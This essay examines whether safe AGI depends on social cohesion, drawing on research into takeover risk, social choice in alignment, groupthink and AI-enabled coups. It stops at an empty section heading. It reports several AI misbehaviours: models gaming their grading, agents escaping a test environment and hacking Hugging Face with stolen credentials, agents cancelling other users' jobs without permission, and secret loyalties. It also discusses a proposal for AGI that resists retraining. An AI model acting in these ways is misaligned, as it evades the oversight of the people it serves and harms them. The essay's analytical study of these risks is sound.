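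Christiano opened the first of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

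The 10% is one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check it against. But Christiano is part of the industry he is warning about, having just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Amodei thinks problems are especially likely once AI systems become more powerful than people, because the systems will then have many more ways to hide their actions.

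### Progress on failures that people can measure

In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano says he expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out the rest themselves.

The same experiment that caught AI agents cheating gives some support to this hope. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking, giving in to harmful requests and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They were trying to raise a score built from three to five tests. On each test, the share of possible improvement that a method achieved was

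(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score),

where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which punishes lopsided progress. A method that achieved 40% of the possible improvement on one test and 10% on another would get √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, and a method that achieved nothing on one of the tests would get zero overall. They also threw out any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

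On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on another test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this.

That comparison favors the AI agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, so the same budget would cover many more failed attempts by agents.

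In a smaller trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This trial matters more for AGI than the work on small models, because people may one day have to rely on weaker AI to help align stronger AI.

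If people can describe a failure and test for it, they can now often reduce it quickly, so it is too strong to say that nobody can make a model pursue a chosen goal more faithfully. But Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a test, and that others may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. They also did not check whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks. A takeover would probably begin with a failure that nobody had thought to measure, or one that the model could hide.

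### Who gives the orders?

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that AGI could be catastrophic even if it did exactly what its operators asked. An AGI far more capable than people would give enormous power to whoever instructed it, and an intent-aligned AGI, by definition, would not itself resist a bad instruction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on his argument, warning that aligned AGI might help a few people take over the world, as misaligned AGI might do by itself. The paper *alignment is not all you need* adds that whoever controlled advanced AI would control production if it replaced workers, rather than amplifying what they could do as the machines of the industrial revolution did.

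Friederich thinks the danger from obedient AGI would last longer. The danger from misalignment falls to almost nothing once people know how to build aligned AGI and do so. But obedient AGI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because power may corrupt its operators and worse people may succeed them. If the chance of catastrophic misuse is 1% a year, the chance over a century is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

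Friederich concludes that misuse is almost certain in time. That conclusion depends on the annual risk not falling too quickly. If the risk started at 1% a year and institutions managed to halve it every decade, the total probability of misuse would never exceed about 18%. This is still a terrible risk, but people could work to reduce it.

His own remedy is to build AGI that is *not* intent-aligned. It would respect human rights, help people flourish and resist anyone who tried to take it over. He compares this AGI to academia, where norms of independence help scholars resist powerful people, and to a constitutional court.

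This would take more social agreement than building an obedient AGI, because people would have to decide what the AGI defends. Friederich says it would be extremely difficult to decide how far to adapt it for societies that do not accept human rights. The AGI would also be somewhat harder to correct. To refuse retraining by a dictator, it would have to distinguish dictators from engineers fixing a fault, and if it got this wrong, nobody might be able to correct it. That seems a major drawback while developers cannot reliably give an AI any goals at all.

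Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think there is a tradeoff between preventing AI takeover and preventing misuse, but not a strict dilemma, since some alignment methods could in principle make takeover less likely without making misuse easier. They argue that many current methods probably do make misuse easier, because a model that follows its developer's wishes more closely is also more useful to a developer who wants to misuse it. To reduce misuse, they look especially to good governance.

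### When everyone has an obedient agent

Friederich worries about a few people controlling AGI. Spreading obedient AI more widely, which might seem to solve this, can create its own problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users had no common goal and had to share a scarce resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full.

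The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in the teams could message each other. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time, with the patient they displaced rebooked. The figures for the other two settings are the value of the completed work as a share of the best achievable value.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
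|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

The group did worse even though every user had an agent working for them, but the users were not enemies, and much of the trouble had little to do with conflict. The result therefore supports the social reply less than it first appears to. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, an agent often confirmed the order before another agent's message had reached it.

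Considerate agents did not always produce better results either. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because some of the cancelled jobs were less valuable.

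Some of the failures were technical. In more than half of the group bookings, the Claude agents made claims about a person that their information didn't support. Most teams also overrode someone's request at least once. The agents were not perfectly obedient, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if everyone had an intent-aligned AGI.

The remedies were procedural and did not require the users to like each other. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, which was better than the single agent. With a lead agent told to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight also did better than the single agent on the computing budget. However, the researchers had decided in advance which work was most valuable, and people in real disputes often disagree about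 that. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that a shared workspace may not have a lead.

### How far the reply succeeds

Suppose AGI is safe only if it follows instructions, which has probability *r*, and if those instructions are tolerable for everybody else, which has probability *g* when the AGI does follow them. Then

P(safe) = r × g.

If r is 10% and g is 50%, the chance of safe AGI is 5%. Raising r by ten percentage points would double that chance to 10%, while raising g by ten points would increase it only to 6%. If r were 90%, raising g by ten points would help more than raising r by ten. So if Christiano is roughly right about how poor the current methods are, the technical problem deserves most of the effort today, and the social problem will matter more as engineers make progress.

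It is therefore reasonable to put the technical problem first, but cohesion is still relevant. Even if r were 100%, the probability of safety would be no higher than g. Division can also reduce r by giving developers a reason to hurry or by preventing governments from stopping them. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe, aligned AI is possible but that we won't get it without regulation.

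Division could also make a technical failure harder to recover from. In Gibbs's account, Christiano warns that an AI trying to escape human control could recruit human allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing its power. In the United States, where few people trust the federal government, many would suspect the government.

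The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo takes both problems seriously. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he gave humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of a future in which countries coordinate on AI and democratic processes decide what values superintelligent systems should have. He also thought that nobody yet knew how to give the systems those values.

The reply is still far from showing that safe AGI requires a cohesive society. *g* is high only if the people who instruct AGI refrain from giving orders that are ruinous for others. They might refrain because they care about everyone else, but a law could have the same effect if someone could enforce it against people who control an AGI.

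## The view that fair procedures can replace cohesion

Pluralists think that people who disagree deeply about how to live can still share rules for AI if they choose them in a way everyone can accept as fair. Most democracies work roughly like this. Voters who expect the other party to govern badly still let it govern when it wins. If people could do the same with AGI, a divided society would not have to unite before it could have safe AGI.

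### Principles that people accept for different reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for principles for AI that people can accept as fair, whether or not those principles are true. He argues that developers should not try to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines, because each of the main Western theories either has very counterintuitive implications or leaves a lot undecided. Even a developer who found the true theory would have no reliable way to convince everyone else, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree.

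He considers three ways to find them. One is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on principles that people hold for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights tend to make people better off. Both groups can sign the same declaration without agreeing on the reasons for it. However, the rights with the widest support are rights not to be harmed, which rule out some actions but don't give an AI a goal. This is less of a problem if safe AGI only has to avoid ruining anybody.

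Agreement can also be shallower than it looks. A 2019 review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they converged on principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but not on what those words meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and some regions, including Africa and Central Asia, were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus on AI.

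Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they were or what they believed. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. This is a good way to notice that a rule is biased, but it gives people little reason to obey the rule once they know their own position, as a company about to build the first AGI would.

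People could also vote on principles. Gabriel thinks this can make the principles binding in a way that a good argument for them does not, because people have actually endorsed them.

All three approaches assume that people are free and equal, and Gabriel wants to include everyone who is "willing to cooperate". A faction that regards its opponents as inferior, or does not want to cooperate, has no reason to take part. So his proposal requires some goodwill, though far less than Kamyshev's definition of cohesion does.

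*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on a single ethics. Some proposals for AI depend on something like this idea. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". Leibo and colleagues treat disagreement as permanent and compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which courts, legislatures and habits of compromise stitch very different communities together.

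They want communities to customize the AI they use, and keep adjusting it, within limits set by the wider society. Users, companies and regulators would each have some authority over AI. For example, a comedy-writing assistant could make jokes that would be out of place on a technical support line, while the company supplying the underlying model would maintain basic safeguards for both.

This works well for choices that communities can make separately, but some decisions about AGI have to be made once, for everybody. If one country bans AGI and its neighbour builds a dangerous one, the ban protects nobody. Leibo and colleagues accept that preventing extinction takes collective action, and they warn that even this goal becomes controversial once people have to decide who pays and which parts of human life to preserve.

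### Three voters and three AI policies

Suppose three voters have to choose between a ban on AGI, a licensing system that lets a few inspected companies build it, and an open policy that lets anyone build it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban | Licensing | Open |
| Ben | Licensing | Open | Ban |
| Cara | Open | Ban | Licensing |

Ana fears AGI and wants as little of it as possible. Ben wants it built carefully, but would rather have it built carelessly than not at all. Cara mainly fears that a few companies will end up with all the power, so she wants AGI for everyone or for no one.

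Each of these rankings is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ana and Cara prefer a ban to licensing, Ana and Ben prefer licensing to an open policy, and Ben and Cara prefer an open policy to a ban. Whichever policy the group chooses, two of the three would prefer a different one.

This also lets whoever sets the order of the votes choose the result. If the group first votes between a ban and licensing, the ban wins and then loses to the open policy. If it starts with licensing against the open policy, licensing wins and then loses to the ban. If it starts with the open policy against the ban, the open policy wins and then loses to licensing. The losers would have good reason to call the procedure unfair.

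A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem in general, because Arrow's theorem applies to every rule for combining rankings. But the theorem shows only that no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions for *every* possible set of rankings. A group whose rankings have some structure may avoid the problem, even if its members want different things.

Suppose Cara decides that if AGI can't be open to everyone, she would rather have licensed AGI than none. Her ranking becomes open, licensing, ban. Licensing now beats the ban with the votes of Ben and Cara, and beats the open policy with the votes of Ana and Ben. This removes the cycle, so the order of the votes no longer matters.

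The three voters each still have a different first choice, but their rankings now all fit one line, running from ban through licensing to open. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*, and the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they rule out majority cycles. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite wins.

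With three options, preferences are single-peaked as long as there is one option that nobody ranks last. This requires very little agreement. People have to agree that the dispute is about how freely developers may build AGI, but they can disagree completely about the answer.

Even so, it may not be an improvement. Cara's worry about concentrated power was reasonable, and the cycle disappeared because she gave that worry less weight. A consistent choice can also be a bad one. In the example of the two company factions, time on site was the only option that neither faction ranked last, but it was the worst one for users.

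### Does discussion help?

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether discussion makes people's preferences more single-peaked. They used nine Deliberative Polls. In each poll, a random sample of people answered questions, spent a weekend discussing the issues in small moderated groups and questioning experts, then answered the same questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven.

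For each issue, the researchers calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. After discussion, this share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. Discussion therefore seems to have helped people agree on what they were arguing about, but agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average.

The improvement averaged 14 points on seven issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy, but there was none on the three most prominent ones. On those three, the share rose by 8 points among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend, but fell by 11 points among those who knew less. If AGI follows the same pattern, it would be best to hold these discussions before most people have made up their minds.

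The study is weaker evidence about bitterly divided groups. People willing to spend a weekend discussing an airport are probably not bitterly divided, and the moderators made sure that nobody dominated. List and colleagues also did not compare trusting groups with distrustful ones, so the method may work only where people already trust each other enough to listen.

### When raters disagree

Developers combine people's preferences whenever they train a model on preference data, usually without calling it a vote. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how bad the results can be when users want different things.

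They assume that each user gets some utility between 0 and 1 from each answer. The chance that a user prefers one answer to another follows the usual formula for preference data, except that β times the difference between the user's utilities for the two answers replaces the difference between the answers' scores. β measures how reliably people pick what is better for them. At β = 10, someone who gets 0.1 more utility from one answer than from the other picks it 73% of the time.

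The trouble is that strong feelings count for too little. Suppose β is 10, and 9% of users get 1 from answer A and nothing from B. The other 91% get 0.02 from B and nothing from A. The minority nearly always pick A, while the majority, who barely care, pick it 45% of the time. A therefore wins about

0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.45 ≈ 50%

of the comparisons. The data make the answers look equally good, although A gives users an average of 0.09 and B only 0.018. If one answer like A is hidden among a hundred like B, the developer can do no better than guess which one it is.

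Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, which is the best average utility any model could have given users, divided by what the trained model actually gives them, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 5 when β is 10. More data from more users would not help. The results for large β are as follows:

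| Method | Worst case if training can change the model freely | Worst case if the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on preference data | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Developers normally limit how far the model may move. The distortion can be unlimited if the developer pairs answers for comparison in an especially bad way.

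Nash learning does as well as any method can with one comparison per user. It searches for a model whose answers users would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival model, rather than giving each answer a score. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, it chooses among the options at random. Given the original rankings of Ana, Ben and Cara, it would choose each policy a third of the time, much like the coin toss that could have helped the two factions.

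These worst cases don't show how much real users lose, but they suggest a way cohesion could help. If a member of the majority counted the gain of just one minority user at more than 2% of her own, she would lean towards A. That threshold is much lower than the two-thirds the factions needed. But she would have to know how much the answer mattered to the other user, and raters who pick what they like best have no reason to find out.

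Better procedures could also help. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. It could help them decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the research that followed.

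Standard training ranks answers roughly by how often each one beats a randomly chosen alternative, at least when the scoring model is flexible enough. This tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, but adding a near-copy of one answer can change the ranking. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and we add a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than the original. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins 40% against A and 100% against its paraphrase. B's average is therefore 70%, so it overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, which fixes the problem if the developer can define close resemblance.

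With a less flexible scoring model, training can even rank one answer above another when every rater prefers the second. This could happen in a perfectly united group too.

Asking each rater to make two comparisons instead of one can help the developer tell whether raters disagree with each other or are merely indifferent. The developer can see whether each person's choices are consistent with each other, and under some conditions this is enough to work out which sets of preferences exist in the population and how common each one is.

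The developer would still have to decide what to do with that information. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first answer. People who disagree about equality will therefore also disagree about the voting rule, and they can't settle that by voting without first choosing a rule for that vote. In practice somebody has to choose the rule, and the people who wanted a different one have to put up with it.

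### Why would the losers accept the result?

Leibo and colleagues give several reasons why people obey rules they dislike. They may think the process was legitimate, as when someone accepts a judge's unfavourable ruling. The state may force them, as the US government did when it enforced school desegregation. Powerful people may uphold a system because they benefit from it, and others may just be used to it. The paper supports these claims with examples and citations but does not measure how much each reason contributes.

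For AGI, several of the reasons losers comply with fair procedures look weak. Nobody is used to the rules yet. Force works only if the enforcer is stronger than the loser, and a company or government with the first AGI might be stronger than anyone who tried to enforce a rule against it.

Self-interest is more promising, because people who lose today may win tomorrow. Suppose two sides face a long series of decisions, each worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and each side expects to win half. A loser can reject the result and take the 1 anyway, but then the procedure collapses, and the resulting conflict leaves each side with 0.2 from every later decision. Let *q* be the chance that the other side will accept its own defeats. If it won't, the procedure collapses from the next decision onwards, whatever the loser does now.

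By complying, the loser gives up 1 now and gains an average of 0.3*q* on each later decision. If each decision matters 90% as much to it as the one before, the later gains add up to

0.3q × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2.7q.

So each side does better by complying if *q* is above about 37%. This can be true even if the two sides loathe each other and each thinks the other will probably cheat. But if *q* is only 20%, self-interest will not keep them complying, however fair the procedure is.

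AGI could make compliance much harder. Suppose the losers see an even chance that each decision will be the last, because the winner will use AGI to control everything afterwards. The 0.9 becomes 0.45, and the later gains add up to only about 0.25*q*. Complying is then not worthwhile, even if they trust the other side completely. This is a good reason to avoid single, irreversible decisions about AGI wherever possible, and to prefer the constant adjustment and divided authority that Leibo and colleagues recommend.

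When self-interest and force both fail, the procedure depends on people thinking it is legitimate. But someone who accepts a defeat for that reason usually trusts the institution that counted the votes or heard the case. Trust in institutions is part of a country's cohesion, so fair procedures reduce a society's need for cohesion but don't remove it. The remaining need could be small. Few Americans trust the federal government, yet most pay their taxes, although the threat of punishment surely helps.

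### Bargaining without agreement

People with different values can also make deals. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought doubt that people's values would converge even with superintelligent advisers. They argue that people today agree that health and wealth are valuable partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. As technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals more directly, small differences between those goals could lead to very different futures.

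But differences in values also create opportunities for *moral trade*. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a much larger scale, a group with ordinary tastes could have the Milky Way while a group that wanted to create as much happiness as possible had the other galaxies. Each could get nearly everything it wanted without persuading the other.

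MacAskill and Moorhouse see several ways for this to fail. Two groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes may have little to trade. If a few people hold all the power, most values may not be represented in the bargaining. If a majority makes the rules, it may ban things that only a minority values. Threats are a worse problem, because they reward people for caring less than others do. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her what she wants.

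They ask how humanity could reach a nearly ideal future, which is a much higher standard than safety. A bargain that wasted most of the universe's potential could still leave everyone alive and free. But threats matter even if the standard is only safety, because someone might carry them out.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that groups could trade without trusting each other. If nobody could break an agreement, it would no longer matter whether the losers were willing to accept it. But both sides would have to trust the AI that enforced the contract, and that AI would already have to be safe. Such contracts might therefore help divided people live together once a safe AGI exists, but they could not help anyone build the first one.

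## The view that cohesion can make AGI more dangerous

Members of a cohesive group can rely on one another, which helps them achieve their goals, whether they want to build a safe AGI or use one to rule a country. Cohesion may also make people reluctant to tell their colleagues that something is wrong. If so, the kind of team that Kamyshev would trust with AGI might be slow to notice its own mistakes.

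### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis set out his theory of *groupthink* in 1971. He argued that members of a close group can want to agree so badly that they stop examining their decisions critically. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the theory and the attempts to test it. Janis based the theory on four American fiascos: the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

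Janis did not think cohesion was enough to cause groupthink. Groups that fell into it also tended to be cut off from outsiders, have a leader who pushed a favourite option, and lack a methodical way of making decisions. He later added stress and like-minded members as conditions. The symptoms of groupthink include taking the group's morality for granted, putting pressure on dissenters, and having "mindguards", members who protect the group from unwelcome information.

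It is easy to imagine this at an AI company. Suppose five engineers all know about a serious flaw in a model, and each independently has a 50% chance of raising it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%.

If the wish to keep the peace reduces each engineer's chance to 10%, the combined chance falls to about 41%. But cohesion could also raise these chances, since people may find it easier to admit doubts to colleagues they trust.

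We can't tell from the historical cases which effect is larger, partly because people disagree about which groups were cohesive. Janis considered the Watergate cover-up his best example of groupthink. Another researcher, Raven, studied twelve people around President Nixon and found that they were loyal to him but not especially fond of each other. Janis replied that only five of them had made the important decisions, and that those five had been on good terms at the time. When a scandal is already famous, researchers may be tempted to choose whom to count as part of the group to suit their theory.

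The missile crisis is also hard to explain if cohesion causes groupthink. McCauley argued in 1989 that President Kennedy's advisers first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which looks like groupthink, and then carefully compared the options before choosing a naval blockade. The advisers presumably liked each other about as much both times, so something else must explain the difference.

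Tetlock and colleagues studied ten such cases in 1992. They scored each decision from books and articles about it, and estimated which conditions led groups to seek agreement. Faults in the group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, but cohesiveness was only weakly linked to it. The jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean fits this pattern. Neck and Moorhead found that it met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but avoided it, which they credited mainly to the jury's methodical procedures.

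### Liking each other and caring about the job

Experiments avoid some of the problems of hindsight. *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen and colleagues, 1994) combined the results of earlier tests and found no significant overall effect of cohesiveness on the quality of decisions. But cohesive groups made worse decisions when they had a directive leader, and as group size increased. The harm was greater when "cohesive" meant that members liked each other than when it meant that they were committed to the task or proud of the group.

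Some experiments give more support to Janis. In *Groupthink*, a 1984 laboratory test, groups of intermediate cohesiveness made the best decisions, while highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the worst. That result came from an analysis with redefined categories of cohesiveness, so it deserves less weight than one predicted in advance. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues gave groups labels to make them more cohesive and also threatened their members' self-esteem. Groups subjected to both made poor decisions, but groups with an excuse for failure did better, perhaps because they no longer had to protect their self-esteem.

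Mullen and Copper, in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, found that cohesive groups generally perform slightly better at their tasks, and attributed this mainly to commitment to the task rather than to liking among members. Beal and colleagues disputed that explanation in 2003, after a new analysis in which liking, task commitment and group pride were each related to performance. Under either explanation, a group can perform a task well without having chosen a good one. A team that is very committed to increasing the time people spend on a website will probably succeed, even if that is bad for them.

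These findings are a mild problem for Kamyshev's argument. He defines cohesion by concern for one another, which seems closer to liking than to commitment to a task, and liking is the component that harmed decisions most. But concern and liking are not the same, and most of the experimental groups had far less at stake than an AI developer does.

The conditions that make cohesion harmful may be common in AI. Some companies have a dominant founder, most keep their work secret, and they race each other. Choi and Kim (1999) report that earlier studies linked closed leadership and outside threats, particularly time pressure, to groupthink and bad decisions, while the effect of cohesiveness was "still inconclusive". An AI company worried about groupthink should therefore probably change how its leaders run meetings before it worries about whether its staff are too cohesive.

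### Clubs and the Nazi party

If cohesion can serve any goal, it should sometimes help people with terrible ones. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) tested this for interwar Germany in *Bowling for Fascism*. They counted 22,127 clubs in surviving directories from 229 towns and cities, including choirs and clubs for gymnastics, chess and animal breeding. They then compared the number of clubs per person with the rate at which people joined the Nazi party between 1925 and January 1933, using a random sample of membership cards.

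In towns with above-median club density, about 35 people per 1,000 joined, compared with 28 per 1,000 elsewhere, a difference of 27%. A one-standard-deviation increase in club density (roughly the gap between an average town and one with a higher density than five-sixths of the others) was associated with at least 15% faster entry. The relationship remained when the researchers adjusted for town size and the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers.

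Clubs gave Nazi members an audience that already trusted them. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to gymnastics clubs for decades when he joined the party in 1929, and he used his position in them to win the party many new members. The data fit this explanation, since existing party members recruited more successfully where there were more clubs. The effect was strongest in the early years, when most people had never met a Nazi.

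Sociable towns may also have been more nationalist or more antisemitic, which could explain why more people there joined the Nazi party. Satyanath and colleagues found no link between club density and medieval pogroms, which do predict antisemitism in the 1920s. They also used membership of gymnastics and singing associations in the 1860s to predict the number of clubs in the 1920s. The nationalism of those earlier associations was mostly liberal, so they are unlikely to have led people to the Nazis except by leaving behind more clubs. More people joined the party in towns where the associations had flourished. This is fairly good evidence that clubs helped the party grow, although the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only towns within the same state.

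The effect on votes was modest. In towns with one standard deviation more clubs, the Nazi vote share was 0.9 percentage points higher in 1928, when the party averaged 3.4% across the towns studied, and 1.4 points higher in March 1933, when it averaged 40%. The clubs mattered mainly because they helped a small party become a large one. The Communists tended to do worse where clubs were dense, so clubs did not help every kind of extremist.

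The political setting made a great difference. Satyanath and colleagues ranked Germany's states by how long the same government or party stayed in office, and by how long at least one of the main democratic parties was in government. The table shows how many standard deviations faster people joined the Nazi party when club density was one standard deviation higher.

| Towns in | Increase in Nazi party entry |
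|---|---|
| Unstable states outside Prussia | 0.44 |
| Prussia, which was fairly stable | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Stable states outside Prussia | −0.02 (not significant) |

Prussia had the same coalition for most of this time. It cracked down on paramilitaries and for long periods banned Hitler from speaking in public. Its rules also required parliament to agree on a new government before removing the old one. But there were few states, and they differed in many ways, so the apparent effect of stability may be due to some other difference between them. Prussia's institutions also could not protect themselves from the national government, which removed the Prussian government in July 1932.

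Satyanath and colleagues conclude that social capital is "neutral" and can serve good or bad ends. But for the argument about AGI, it matters whose cohesion they measured. Germany had many clubs but was bitterly divided, with paramilitaries on the right and left. Kamyshev explains civil wars as happening in countries full of cohesive clusters that don't add up to a cohesive nation, and he could describe Germany the same way. The study therefore shows that close local ties can be dangerous inside a divided country, but not that Germany would have been in more danger if Germans had trusted one another more widely.

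### A coup with few accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They are most concerned about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects. In their scenario, AI systems surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

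*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. AI that does their work would remove this check. A developer might also give a system a *secret loyalty*, so that it appears to serve everyone but serves one person. Or a few senior officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup. These scenarios make Friederich's worry about obedient AGI and concentrated power more specific.

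To see how much the number of accomplices matters, suppose a plot fails if anyone it needs refuses to take part, and that people decide independently. The chance that nobody refuses is:

| Chance that each person refuses | 100 people needed | 5 people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 77% |
| 1% | 37% | 95% |

Loyalty greatly helps plotters who need a hundred people, but a plot that needs only five has a good chance even if they are not unusually loyal. Real coups can survive a few refusals, so the true chances of success for large groups would be higher. AI therefore makes a close-knit leadership more dangerous at first, but human cohesion would no longer matter to the plot if one person could eventually do everything with AI.

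Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check systems for secret loyalties and share access to the best systems among several parties. They want governments to increase oversight and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Some of these measures work better if the people involved are not too close, because a supplier who would cover for a rival is a poor safeguard against that rival. But the public might resist a coup better if it were united, because a divided public may contain a large faction that is happy to see the other side lose.

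### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The background, as Chan (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, was an incident OpenAI had revealed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate.

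OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denies firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and says its work requires "a high degree of trust". It did not give more specific reasons.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also says the three fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

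Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, especially if the secrets could help someone misuse its models. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for the kind of openness that lets others find its mistakes. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may become more careful about what they tell investigators.

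The OpenAI case illustrates a dispute over dissent, but it does not prove that cohesion suppresses warnings. Nobody measured how cohesive the company was, and its public quarrel with former staff does not suggest a group that was too close. The case does show that "trust" can mean two different things at an AI developer. Managers may want to trust staff to keep information inside the company, while staff may want to trust managers not to punish them for raising a problem. A company could have a lot of the first kind of trust and very little of the second.

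### Does concern for everyone answer the objection?

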